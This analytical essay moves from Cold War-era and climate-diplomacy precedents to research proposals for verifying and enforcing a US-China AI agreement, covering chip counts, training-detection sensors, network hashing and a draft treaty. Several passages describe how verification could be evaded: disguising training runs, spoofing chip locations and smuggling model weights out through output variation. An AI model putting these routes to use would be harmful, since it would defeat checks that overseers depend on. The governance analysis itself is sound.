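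The certifications may have been literally true for some of this time. A Congressional Research Service report, reposted as Eurasia Review's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons*, says it is unclear when Pakistan produced a workable device. But the president was a poor judge of the question, because refusing to certify would have ended a partnership he wanted to keep. Adelman's agency had the technical knowledge and less stake in the Afghan war, but it could only advise. The size of the penalty also discouraged enforcement. Congressman James Leach complained in 1987 that the Solarz Amendment put so much pressure on the administration that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". He suggested a partial cut in aid instead.

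### Why certification stopped in 1990

The end of the Soviet occupation removed the main reason for reading the law generously, but not at once. Nearly eight months after the last Soviet troops left, Bush signed the two-line *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Bush, 1989), which repeated the statute's wording and cited no evidence. He stopped making the determination a year later after concluding that Pakistan had developed a bomb, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

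Pakistan's programme had probably advanced in the meantime, so the change in American interests cannot explain everything. But Pakistan had come close to meeting the administration's definition of possession by 1986, when the Afghan war was at its height. The war is the most likely reason similar evidence did not stop the aid earlier. In December 1987 Norman Wulf, a member of Adelman's staff, warned that without nuclear restraint from Pakistan, Washington would be unlikely to maintain a significant relationship with it after the war.

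Whether Washington had to overlook Pakistan's nuclear program for so long depends on how Zia would have responded to pressure. Some Western diplomats expected Pakistan to seek a deal with Moscow over Afghanistan if American aid ended. Adelman did not want to end the aid, and he accepted that Zia might reduce his help to the rebels. He proposed halting military sales for about two months during a policy review, and expected Zia to stop producing bomb-grade uranium rather than lose American weapons. Reagan never tried this. Zia had his own reasons to resist the Soviet army, which made a complete break with Washington less likely.

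Events after 1990 give Adelman some support. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan and withheld 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered (Pressler (1995)). A confidential British document, *Pages 72-73 from FCO 177-8* (2023), records a later American mission to Islamabad. The Pakistanis said that they had met two of Washington's three conditions for resuming certification, by stopping the production of highly enriched uranium and its conversion into metal. They refused to meet the third, which was to destroy the bomb cores they already had, because of domestic politics. So a real penalty apparently produced some restraint, but only after Pakistan had the cores.

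The delay had lasted almost nine years since the 1981 exception. Much of the harm fell on India, which faced a nuclear-armed neighbour, but countries much further away were also harmed. A. Q. Khan, who led the enrichment work at Kahuta, later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Washington had known about his buying network since the early years of the Afghan war, though firmer American pressure might not have stopped him.

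### Climate talks and forced labour in Xinjiang

In January 2021 the United States accused China of committing genocide against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang. The Biden administration kept the accusation and opened climate talks with Beijing a few months later. Its climate envoy, John Kerry, argued that the two subjects had to be kept separate. China emits more carbon dioxide than any other country, and the damage from its emissions does not depend on how it treats its citizens. Talks that waited for progress on human rights might never begin. Kerry also promised not to trade human rights for a climate agreement.

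Keeping human rights out of climate talks is a different commitment from refusing to trade them for a climate agreement. Leaving the subject out of one set of meetings does no harm if other officials are free to act on it. If they hold back to protect the meetings, human rights have been traded, even if nobody says so. When a reporter in Glasgow asked John Kerry, the US climate envoy, about forced labour in November 2021, he answered that it was "not my lane". He kept the first commitment and left the second to the rest of the government.

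The two subjects were hard to separate in practice. Xinjiang made nearly half of the world's polysilicon, the main raw material for solar panels, and Kerry himself had told Congress that forced labour was probably involved in making some of the panels. Penalties for forced labour would therefore make replacing fossil fuels in the United States slower and more expensive.

Congress restricted imports from Xinjiang even though the United States and China were cooperating on climate change. The two governments issued a joint climate declaration in Glasgow on 10 November 2021, and six weeks later Biden signed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. Since June 2022, American customs officers have had to presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involved forced labour. Importers can bring in such goods only with "clear and convincing evidence" to the contrary. The law makes polysilicon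 a priority for enforcement.

The Xinjiang law reverses the arrangement that failed with Pakistan. Under the Pressler Amendment, aid continued as long as a president who wanted it to continue signed a certificate. Under the Xinjiang law, goods are kept out unless the importer proves they were made without forced labor, and no climate negotiator has to certify anything. Customs officers held up large numbers of solar panels in 2022, so American solar developers bore some of the burden of enforcement. The law does not free anyone in Xinjiang, and companies can send the same goods to other countries, so the people forced to make them may have gained little.

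Beijing did not accept that climate could be separated from other issues. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned Kerry in September 2021 that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis if the rest of the relationship was a desert. China suspended the climate talks in August 2022, about six weeks after the import ban took effect, but its stated reason was a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives. The talks resumed that November, and a year later the two governments issued another joint climate statement while the import ban was still in force.

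The climate talks were an easier test than the wartime alliance. Each country mainly had to take steps it already had reasons to take, and China could suspend the talks for three months without putting anyone in immediate danger. Stalin could have done far more harm by withdrawing his cooperation in 1943. Even so, American officials accused China of genocide and banned its goods in 2021 and 2022 while negotiating with it about emissions, and the dispute that interrupted the negotiations was about Taiwan.

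## Proposals for checking an AI agreement

The governments that overlooked the Katyn massacre and Pakistan's enrichment plant already had good evidence about both. Under an AI agreement, the first difficulty would be getting evidence. Inspectors could count AI chips today if governments let them in. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, though in 2026 several research groups tested ways to do it on working chips. Checking that a human controls a weapon is harder still.

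American, Chinese and European researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. They divide the ways the two countries could check each other into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Judging by the labels, a visiting inspector belongs to the first group, a cryptographic record to the second and a sensor in a data centre to the third. The researchers consider the methods complementary and say that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research and testing.

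### Four claims that inspectors could check

A promise that "AI will remain under human control" is too vague to check. Inspectors could instead check how many AI chips a state holds, where they are, whether any training run exceeded a limit, and whether the model a company offers to the public is the one evaluators tested.

The most detailed plan for checking such claims comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND Corporation. They separate two tasks. The verifier must confirm that the work a state declares complies with the rules, and that the state has not left any large-scale work undeclared. They propose six layers of checks for this:

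- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The plan covers work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, so it would leave most companies and universities alone.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* gives an example of a promise these methods might check. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute, and failing to declare one would be a breach. Inspectors would only have to determine whether a large run had taken place without a declaration, not whether a model was dangerous. But somebody still has to choose the limit, and Baker and colleagues warn that a state can comply fully with a technical rule that fails to reduce the danger.

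### How accurate a chip count has to be

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and a cheating state wants to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. It needs:

10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, according to estimates by the research institute Epoch AI used in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch attributes 1.12 million of them to China. Inspectors who overlooked 2.6% of China's chips could miss enough for the whole forbidden run. In a country with 10 million chips, overlooking 0.3% would be enough.

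The required accuracy depends heavily on the limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set an outright ban, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The table covers that range, using the same assumptions and a power draw of about one kilowatt per chip.

| Limit (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Share of 1.12 million chips | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 289,000 | 26% | 290 MW |
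| 10^26 | 29,000 | 2.6% | 29 MW |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 0.26% | 2.9 MW |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.026% | 0.3 MW |

A state that trains more slowly needs fewer chips, and about 7,900 are enough to finish the 10^26 run in a year. Better training methods may also let developers reach the same dangerous ability with less compute, and negotiators would then have to lower the limit and count more accurately.

Even a perfect count of the chips would not be enough to rule out a violation, because a state could declare all 1.12 million and secretly divert 2.6% of their working time to the forbidden run. Inspectors therefore need to know how the chips are used as accurately as they know how many there are.

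### Registers and inspections

A register lists each chip, its owner and its location, and inspectors check the register by counting chips and installing cameras. This method is easier for a government to accept because it reveals almost nothing about what the chips are used for. It is also the most mature method, and Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately.

New chips are easier to register because their supply chain depends on a few companies. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A register could therefore record each new chip's path from the factory to a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could currently build a secret factory for such chips.

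Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for more than 30 of the forbidden runs at once. Inspectors in North Korea found missing plutonium by comparing it with the waste that reprocessing leaves behind. For chips, the nearest equivalent is a manufacturer's sales records, which become less useful each time somebody resells the chips.

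A chip's response time could also help to prove where it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a check that measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server at a known place. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the message and the answer together take 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area further. No inspector has to visit, and the owner reveals only a rough location. But the chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

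The export paper recommends developing such checks for American export controls first and using them for an AI agreement later. That would test the technology early, but it would also strengthen Chinese suspicions that an American safety proposal is a way to enforce the chip restrictions.

Auditors could also examine how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. Banks do something similar when they report suspicious payments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the comparison is limited because an organisation with its own chips does not need a cloud company.

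### Satellites and electricity records

Satellites can look for a state's undeclared chips without its permission. They work best on large sites. At about 10 MW, or 10,000 chips, a data centre usually needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. At 1 MW it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 0.1 MW it fits in a shipping container.

Koopmanschap and Barten take this threshold from an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which identified every data centre in his sample above 10 MW and none below. A single site for the 10^26 run would draw 29 MW and should be visible by satellite. If the state spread the chips over 29 sites of 1 MW each, the sites would probably go undetected, but they would need good connections to work together.

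Electricity records reveal customers who draw the same amount of power day and night. Data centres do this, but so do smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, by one estimate, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Investigators also need the electricity company's help, which a cheating government could prevent.

The 10 MW figure comes from one study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But it assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might manage to conceal even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

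### Sensors that recognise training

At a declared site, inspectors need to distinguish training from inference, when a finished model answers requests. During training, the chip repeatedly calculates how to improve the model and then updates it. These extra steps change the pattern of electric current, so a sensor may detect training without reading any data.

Three groups published tests of this idea in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe with a detector that learned the pattern of permitted work, without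 being taught what training looks like, and raised an alarm at anything different.

| Test | Material | Main result | Weakest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% classified correctly, with false alarms on 3.06% of other work | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest disguised work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% classified correctly on models new to the detector | 48–88% detection of one disguise |
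| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | All 188 hidden periods of training found, with one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | None of the 188 found after a fault in the reference recordings |

Even low error rates would produce many false alarms across a whole country. Suppose China's 1.12 million chips all carry the first detector, 29,000 of them are working on the forbidden run, and the rest are answering requests. A false-alarm rate of 3.06% would flag about 33,000 chips doing permitted work, more than the number working on the forbidden run. Repeated readings would remove many of these errors if they were random, but would help much less if some kind of permitted work always resembled training. At the rate of Kimpson's single alarm in 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few for a reliable rate.

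A more basic weakness of the built-in readings is that the operator controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that other security features prevent tampering. An external probe avoids this problem, but the inspecting side must install and guard it.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference and found that they slowed training by 28% to 69%. If the same slowdowns applied to the 10^26 run, a state would need between 40,000 and 94,000 chips to finish in 100 days. A disguise that evades the sensor would therefore make the breach larger and easier to notice in other ways. The detector found at least 99% of training under three of the disguises. The researchers designed an additional rule for the fourth, which raised detection to at least 98%.

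Kimpson's results depend on the recordings of permitted work that the detector learns from. If inspectors leave something out, the detector may raise constant alarms, which would reveal the mistake. Other mistakes, or training that the operator slips into the recordings, can make it miss forbidden work without false alarms to reveal the problem. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly run known training on the chip to check that the detector raises an alarm. Even then, an alarm means only that the chip is doing something its operator did not declare. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation before anyone decides whether there has been a breach.

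These tests are still far from the conditions of a real agreement. Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters on a single chip, and the largest machines in the first study had eight chips. A forbidden run would use thousands of chips together, and the government behind it could study the detector in advance.

### Network records and repeated calculations

Inspectors could also record the data that enters and leaves a data centre without reading it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that turns the data into hashes, short digital fingerprints that no longer match if anyone alters the data. The inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there repeat the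 calculation and check that it produces the declared result.

Random sampling makes it practical to check records by repeating the calculations. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k samples include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 0.1% of the records false, 3,200 samples give a 96% chance. If an operator in the chip example diverts 2.6% of the chips' time and falsifies the records for it, 115 random samples have a 95% chance of including a false record. This method works only if the computers can recognise a false record when they repeat the calculation, and it does not cover chips that never entered the register.

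The proposed device contains no processor that both governments must trust. Optical splitters send copies of the same light signal to each side, so the operator can see that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can see that nobody has altered them. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, but they expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

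Its main weakness is that it records traffic only at the edge of the data centre. An operator could train a forbidden model inside and try to smuggle it out, perhaps by hiding it in the small natural variation in an AI model's answers. In the worst case considered, a site with 200,000 chips could leak a terabyte, enough for a large model, in less than three days. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying data out of the building or connecting a second line.

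To repeat the calculations, the two governments need a computing facility that both trust with their companies' secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cryptography may help. Lawfare describes methods that let one side run agreed code on private data and prove the result correct while keeping the data hidden. An American laboratory could, in principle, prove that it had stayed under the compute limit without showing its model to China.

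Two pilots are testing parts of this. Amodo is combining network devices with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its article *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes its findings, including failures. Amodo's article reports no error rates for either pilot. Amodo has an interest in the field's success, and it also hosted the H200s that Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp used.

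### Security features and the identity of a model

Chips could keep records of their own work. Some already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing, which protects a program and its data from whoever operates the machine. Stronger versions of these features could log each calculation for later inspection. A few designs would also block forbidden uses.

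Baker and colleagues think that security features inside the chips could eventually give the most exact evidence of any method, but they also find severe security problems. Chinese inspectors would have to rely on chips that American companies designed, and American inspectors on chips from Chinese suppliers. Either side might fear a hidden flaw that only the maker knows about. Many existing chips are also too insecure for the purpose, so operators might have to replace them.

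Putting a separate secure processor beside each chip would mean replacing less hardware. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment engineers needed to develop.

Similar features could show whether the public is using the model that evaluators tested. The evaluators would load the model into a protected part of a chip and take its hash. Later, the chips that serve the public would produce a hash of the model they are running. Matching hashes would show that the models are the same, but not that the tests were any good. Companies also change their models often, so an agreement would have to specify which changes require new tests.

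The same model can also behave differently when a company gives it new instructions or tools. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on a Tsinghua University website, argues for a fuller record, with tamper-evident logs of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Outsiders could then examine an incident without relying on the developer's account.

### Auditors, whistleblowers and intelligence

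An auditor stationed permanently at a data centre can watch deliveries, check the machines against the register and ask why a room has been closed. The auditor may also notice things that no sensor was set up to measure. In the arrangement that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient for declared sites, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Under the INF Treaty, each side accepted resident inspectors at one missile plant, but a large AI industry would need auditors at many private sites.

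Inspectors' effectiveness depends on what the host lets them see. British and American experts who visited Soviet biological institutes knew from a defector what to look for, but their hosts still blocked access to rooms and gave false explanations. Closer access also puts more of the operator's secrets at risk. An auditor who reads training code to rule out a forbidden run may learn how to build a better model.

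Whistleblower programmes are cheap and governments could start them soon. The United Nations' advisory brief *verification of frontier ai* (2025) recommends protections that let employees confirm or dispute their employers' claims, and warns that companies' own reports cannot replace outside checks. Whether anyone comes forward depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. As an invented example, suppose each person who knows about a forbidden run has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know, the chance of at least one report is 87%. The chance falls to 26% if only 30 know, which is the number of people cleared for weapons work at the Soviet institute Vector.

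Employees who know about a breach may be too frightened to speak, particularly if their own government ordered it. Inspectors could interview staff and look for contradictions, but a well-prepared employee may lie successfully.

Intelligence agencies can search for hidden sites without anyone's consent by intercepting messages or recruiting an insider. But a government may be unable to publish the evidence they find without losing the source. The United States had this problem with Chinese cyber theft and Russia's missile.

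Baker and colleagues want several layers of verification so that one can catch what another misses. If three methods each miss 30% of breaches and their failures are independent, only 2.7% of breaches will escape all three. But the failures are not always independent, because a power sensor, a network device and a resident auditor all depend on knowing where the data centre is. For an undeclared site, a government would have to rely mainly on satellites, informants, spies and gaps in the chip records.

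### Why human control of weapons is harder to check

After Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the two countries agreed that humans should be involved in major military actions. Chinese inspectors visiting an American drone unit to check this might find a console where an officer must press a button to approve each attack. They could not tell from the console whether the drone would also attack without approval. Even if they read all the software, a technician could install a different version after they left.

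A promise to keep humans involved in drone attacks is harder to check than a limit on chips or training runs. Inspectors can count chips, and a forbidden training run takes months and a great deal of power. But an army can remove the human decision from a drone with a software update that doesn't noticeably change its power consumption. The breach may occur only during a war, when neither side would admit inspectors. The promise also needs to define involvement, because an officer who approves 100 targets in a minute has technically made 100 decisions but has probably not considered any of them.

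Inspectors who examined the drone closely enough to answer these questions would also learn how to defeat it. Harack and colleagues similarly think that governments could check rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. A log like those Dong proposes might later show who approved an attack, if the drone survived and its owner handed the log over.

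Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a general explanation for such differences in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why states agree to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe consider how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military use from its civilian one. If they cannot do so from a distance, they need intrusive inspections. Vaynman and Volpe also consider how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, because wider use means an inspection may expose more unrelated secrets. Agreements are hardest to reach when the two uses are difficult to distinguish and the technology is widely used, because inspections close enough to detect cheating would reveal too much.

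AI seems to fit that description. The same chips can train a medical model or one that selects targets, and hospitals, banks, armies and intelligence agencies all use them. How much this matters depends on what the states promise. A ban on every training run above 10^26 FLOP applies to medical and military models alike, so inspectors have to recognise a very large run but don't need to know what it is for. They would need to know that if the rule applied only to military models.

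Enforcing a general ban could still expose secrets, because inspectors might have to enter a data centre that also does secret work. Sensors and hashes are meant to limit what inspectors learn there. Moving military computing to separate sites would also help, but rivals would want to know what happened at those sites.

### Auditors now or new hardware first

The researchers disagree more about what governments should do with the methods that work today than about which methods those are. Scher and Thiergart say the great majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but they think governments could check many agreements soon, because inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology. Baker and colleagues likewise expect whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence to provide some assurance with little preparation. But they think states could probably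 evade the chip-based methods and external devices until engineers make substantial progress.

The argument for developing hardware first is mainly about secrecy. Few governments would let a rival's auditor read the code of their best AI models, but they might accept a device that reveals only whether a training run stayed under the limit. Amodo favours building such tools before governments decide which rules they want, so that they have a choice when they do.

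Auditors could start by checking the number and location of chips at declared sites. New hardware would help but is not essential. Harack and colleagues also find that existing hardware is enough to check some agreements, while others need major investment. A limit on training is harder to check. For now, auditors would need to see far more of the operators' work than Washington or Beijing is likely to allow, and the 2026 prototypes are not reliable enough to replace that access.

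Better sensors could show what a known chip is doing, but they could not recover the history of chips that companies had bought, moved or resold while governments waited for the technology. An early count of chips would give later inspectors a baseline. It would also test whether the two governments can settle practical questions, such as who may enter a site and how much notice inspectors must give. Disputes over such questions delayed the first visits to Soviet biological institutes for months.

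For chips whose use governments cannot check, Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that the operator switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This cruder option would need little new technology, but the owners would have to leave very expensive equipment idle until a better method was ready.

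## Proposals for responding to a breach of an AI agreement

The AI promises that Washington and Beijing have made so far state no consequence for a breach. Researchers have proposed several. One draft treaty lets a council of the two governments decide the consequence and allows military force as a last resort. Another proposal builds the rules into AI chips, and a third relies on each side's fear that the other will sabotage its data centres.

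### A draft treaty with strict limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. It wants governments to ban superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty for such a ban. In July 2026 Scher and colleagues published a conference version with the same main thresholds.

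The United States and China would be the first members and form an Executive Council. Other states could join later. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips and review training runs.

| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training runs | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
| Further training of finished models | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
| Permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP | Need a report in advance and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
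| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) | Must move to declared, monitored sites within 120 days |
| Register of these chips | Updated at least every 90 days |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice and approval |

The limits are low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, could not legally be trained again. The chip rule supports the training limit because someone with a small, unmonitored set of chips could not break the ban in any useful time. Sixteen H100s running at full theoretical speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

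According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close, and a data centre would have to shut down if inspectors could not tell what its chips were doing. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified that they had been destroyed.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. The treaty would therefore control or ban work on more efficient training, faster AI chips and training spread across many sites. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate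 that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to follow many of them. But they concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI. Even if another government learned of such a project, it would find little to inspect or seize.

### The vote of the accused

Suppose the United States suspects a secret training run in China. Under the draft, it notifies China, the council and the head of the technical body. China must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the United States is not satisfied, it can ask the council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Once the council approves, China has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Until then, officials can search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections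 a year.

If Beijing used all five days and the council approved the inspection at once, inspectors would enter on about the sixth day. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example, which needed 100 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in one day. By the sixth day they would have done about twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. That would be a clear breach, but the drafters set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, so the response could still come in time. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would leave much less time to respond, because the other side might not be sure of a breach until the run was almost over.

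The voting rule is a bigger problem than the timetable. The council can approve an inspection only by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The same rule seems to apply to findings of a violation. If the council found one, it could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. But if one of the two founding members accused the other, the accused would have to vote for its own punishment. The Soviet Union's UN veto gave it similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention.

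For declared training, the draft requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve each permitted run above 10^22 FLOP. Either government could therefore stop a run its rival had declared, but could not open a building where it suspected a hidden one.

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has the opposite voting rule. Its inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the council's members vote to stop them. On a council of two, this rule would let either government insist on an inspection, and the limit of 20 inspections a year would restrain a government that wanted to harass its rival. The snapback clause in the Iran deal solved the veto problem in much the same way.

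The consensus rule makes more sense against third countries. Abecassis, one of the drafters, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent threat. If a smaller state started a forbidden project, the United States and China could agree to inspect or punish it, and that state would have no vote. The coalition would be much less useful if one of its two leaders were the suspect.

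### Permission to use force

If the council is deadlocked, Article XII lets a member act alone. A state with "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder measures such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Countries that never joined the treaty or have left it are also possible targets.

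The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accuser doesn't have to prove what a model was for, as it would under the Biological Weapons Convention or the 2015 cyber agreement. But a company that goes slightly over the limits gives other states the same legal ground for an attack as a government making a serious bid for dominance would. Any action must still be necessary and proportionate. The attacking state would judge this first, and the council would review its judgement afterwards, when the United States or China could presumably block criticism of its own attack.

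To prevent abuse, the attacker must publish its reasons, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not seize territory or try to change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets the conditions, but a nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed would be unlikely to keep that promise. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far the right covers attacks that have not yet happened.

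The draft's precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer attack on Iranian centrifuges and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. After the 2025 strikes, inspectors lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. The draft does not address a similar risk for AI: if a government bombed a declared data centre, its rival could move the surviving chips somewhere secret and keep inspectors out.

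Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that a threat deters better when everyone understands it, and that an explicit text can also set limits on force. The article does answer Iklé's question about what follows detection. But an American threat to bomb China over a training run slightly above the limit is hard to believe, so it is unlikely to deter small breaches.

Leaving the treaty would require 12 months' notice. During that time the departing state would have to hand over its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. A government that has decided to leave has little reason to comply. The drafters acknowledge this and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently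 shut down each other's chips.

The drafters also admit that the treaty lacks political will at present and that the United States would lose its lead in AI under it. They suggest reaching it in stages, starting with joint declarations, followed by direct communication and advance notice of large training runs, and then tested limits. The incident channel announced in September 2026 resembles an early part of this plan. Formal penalties would apply only under the full treaty, so the early promises would depend on goodwill and whatever pressure each government could exert by itself.

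### Chips that report their work or block it

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would make chips part of the response. Each AI chip would have a second processor beside it, inside a sealed enclosure designed to disable the device if anyone tampered with it. The second processor could give outsiders reliable evidence of what the chip had done, or stop it from doing certain work. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) of a series commissioned by the British research agency ARIA describes two types of agreement that could use such chips.

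In a verification-based agreement, the chips only provide evidence of compliance, and each government decides for itself whether that evidence is satisfactory. A government that finds it unsatisfactory retaliates by other means, most likely by abandoning the limits too. It could do so almost immediately, but the dangerous race would then resume and harm that government as well as the one that cheated.

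In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips also enforce the rules. For example, they might block any training run above a set amount of compute unless the model had passed certain safety checks. The forbidden run would not start, so no council would have to vote and no government impose sanctions. A state could not abandon the agreement suddenly. It would have to manufacture ordinary chips again or find a way around the controls, and manufacturing would take long enough for others to notice.

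Building a treaty's rules into chips requires engineers to translate them into a computer program. A limit on compute is fairly simple to program, but a rule against helping terrorists is much harder because the same calculation may be harmless or dangerous depending on how someone uses the result. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that even chips with built-in rules would need some human inspection.

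Governments would also have to trust the devices. Existing security features on commercial chips were designed for lower stakes. Rival states could design new ones together, or put two processors in each device, one from each side, and lock the device if their results differed. Inspectors would test a sample of finished devices. If they examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. They would probably miss a single altered device. One device might be enough to steal a powerful model, though far from enough to train one. The roughly 20 million AI chips already in use have no such device, and governments would still have to track them.

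### Who controls the rules

Someone must be able to update the rules on the chips, since AI methods change and engineers will find faults. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving this power to a small group of major states, called approvers. The manufacturer would build the approvers' digital keys into every device, and each device would accept new rules only if all the approvers had signed them. The rules would expire after, for example, three months, and any chip without the next version would then stop working.

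A veto for each approver would keep one government from using the rules against another's companies. But it would also let the government least worried about AI decide how strict the rules could be. If a large majority could change the rules instead, that majority might slow down a type of chip that only one country used, so major states would probably insist on a veto.

The approvers also need a procedure for when they disagree, or every chip will shut down when the old rules expire. The suggested solution lets a majority extend the existing rules. If the United States and China are the only approvers, a majority means both of them, so either could threaten to let the world's AI chips shut down. If one signature were enough, either government could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

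The danger would be greater if one state found a way to defeat the controls on its own chips. It could train whatever it liked, then veto any change that would free its rival's chips or repair the fault. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than one with built-in rules. Its members could abandon the limits as soon as they detected cheating, which would shorten the cheat's lead. Built-in rules would have the advantage only if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive victory, which Aarne and Petrie consider unlikely at present.

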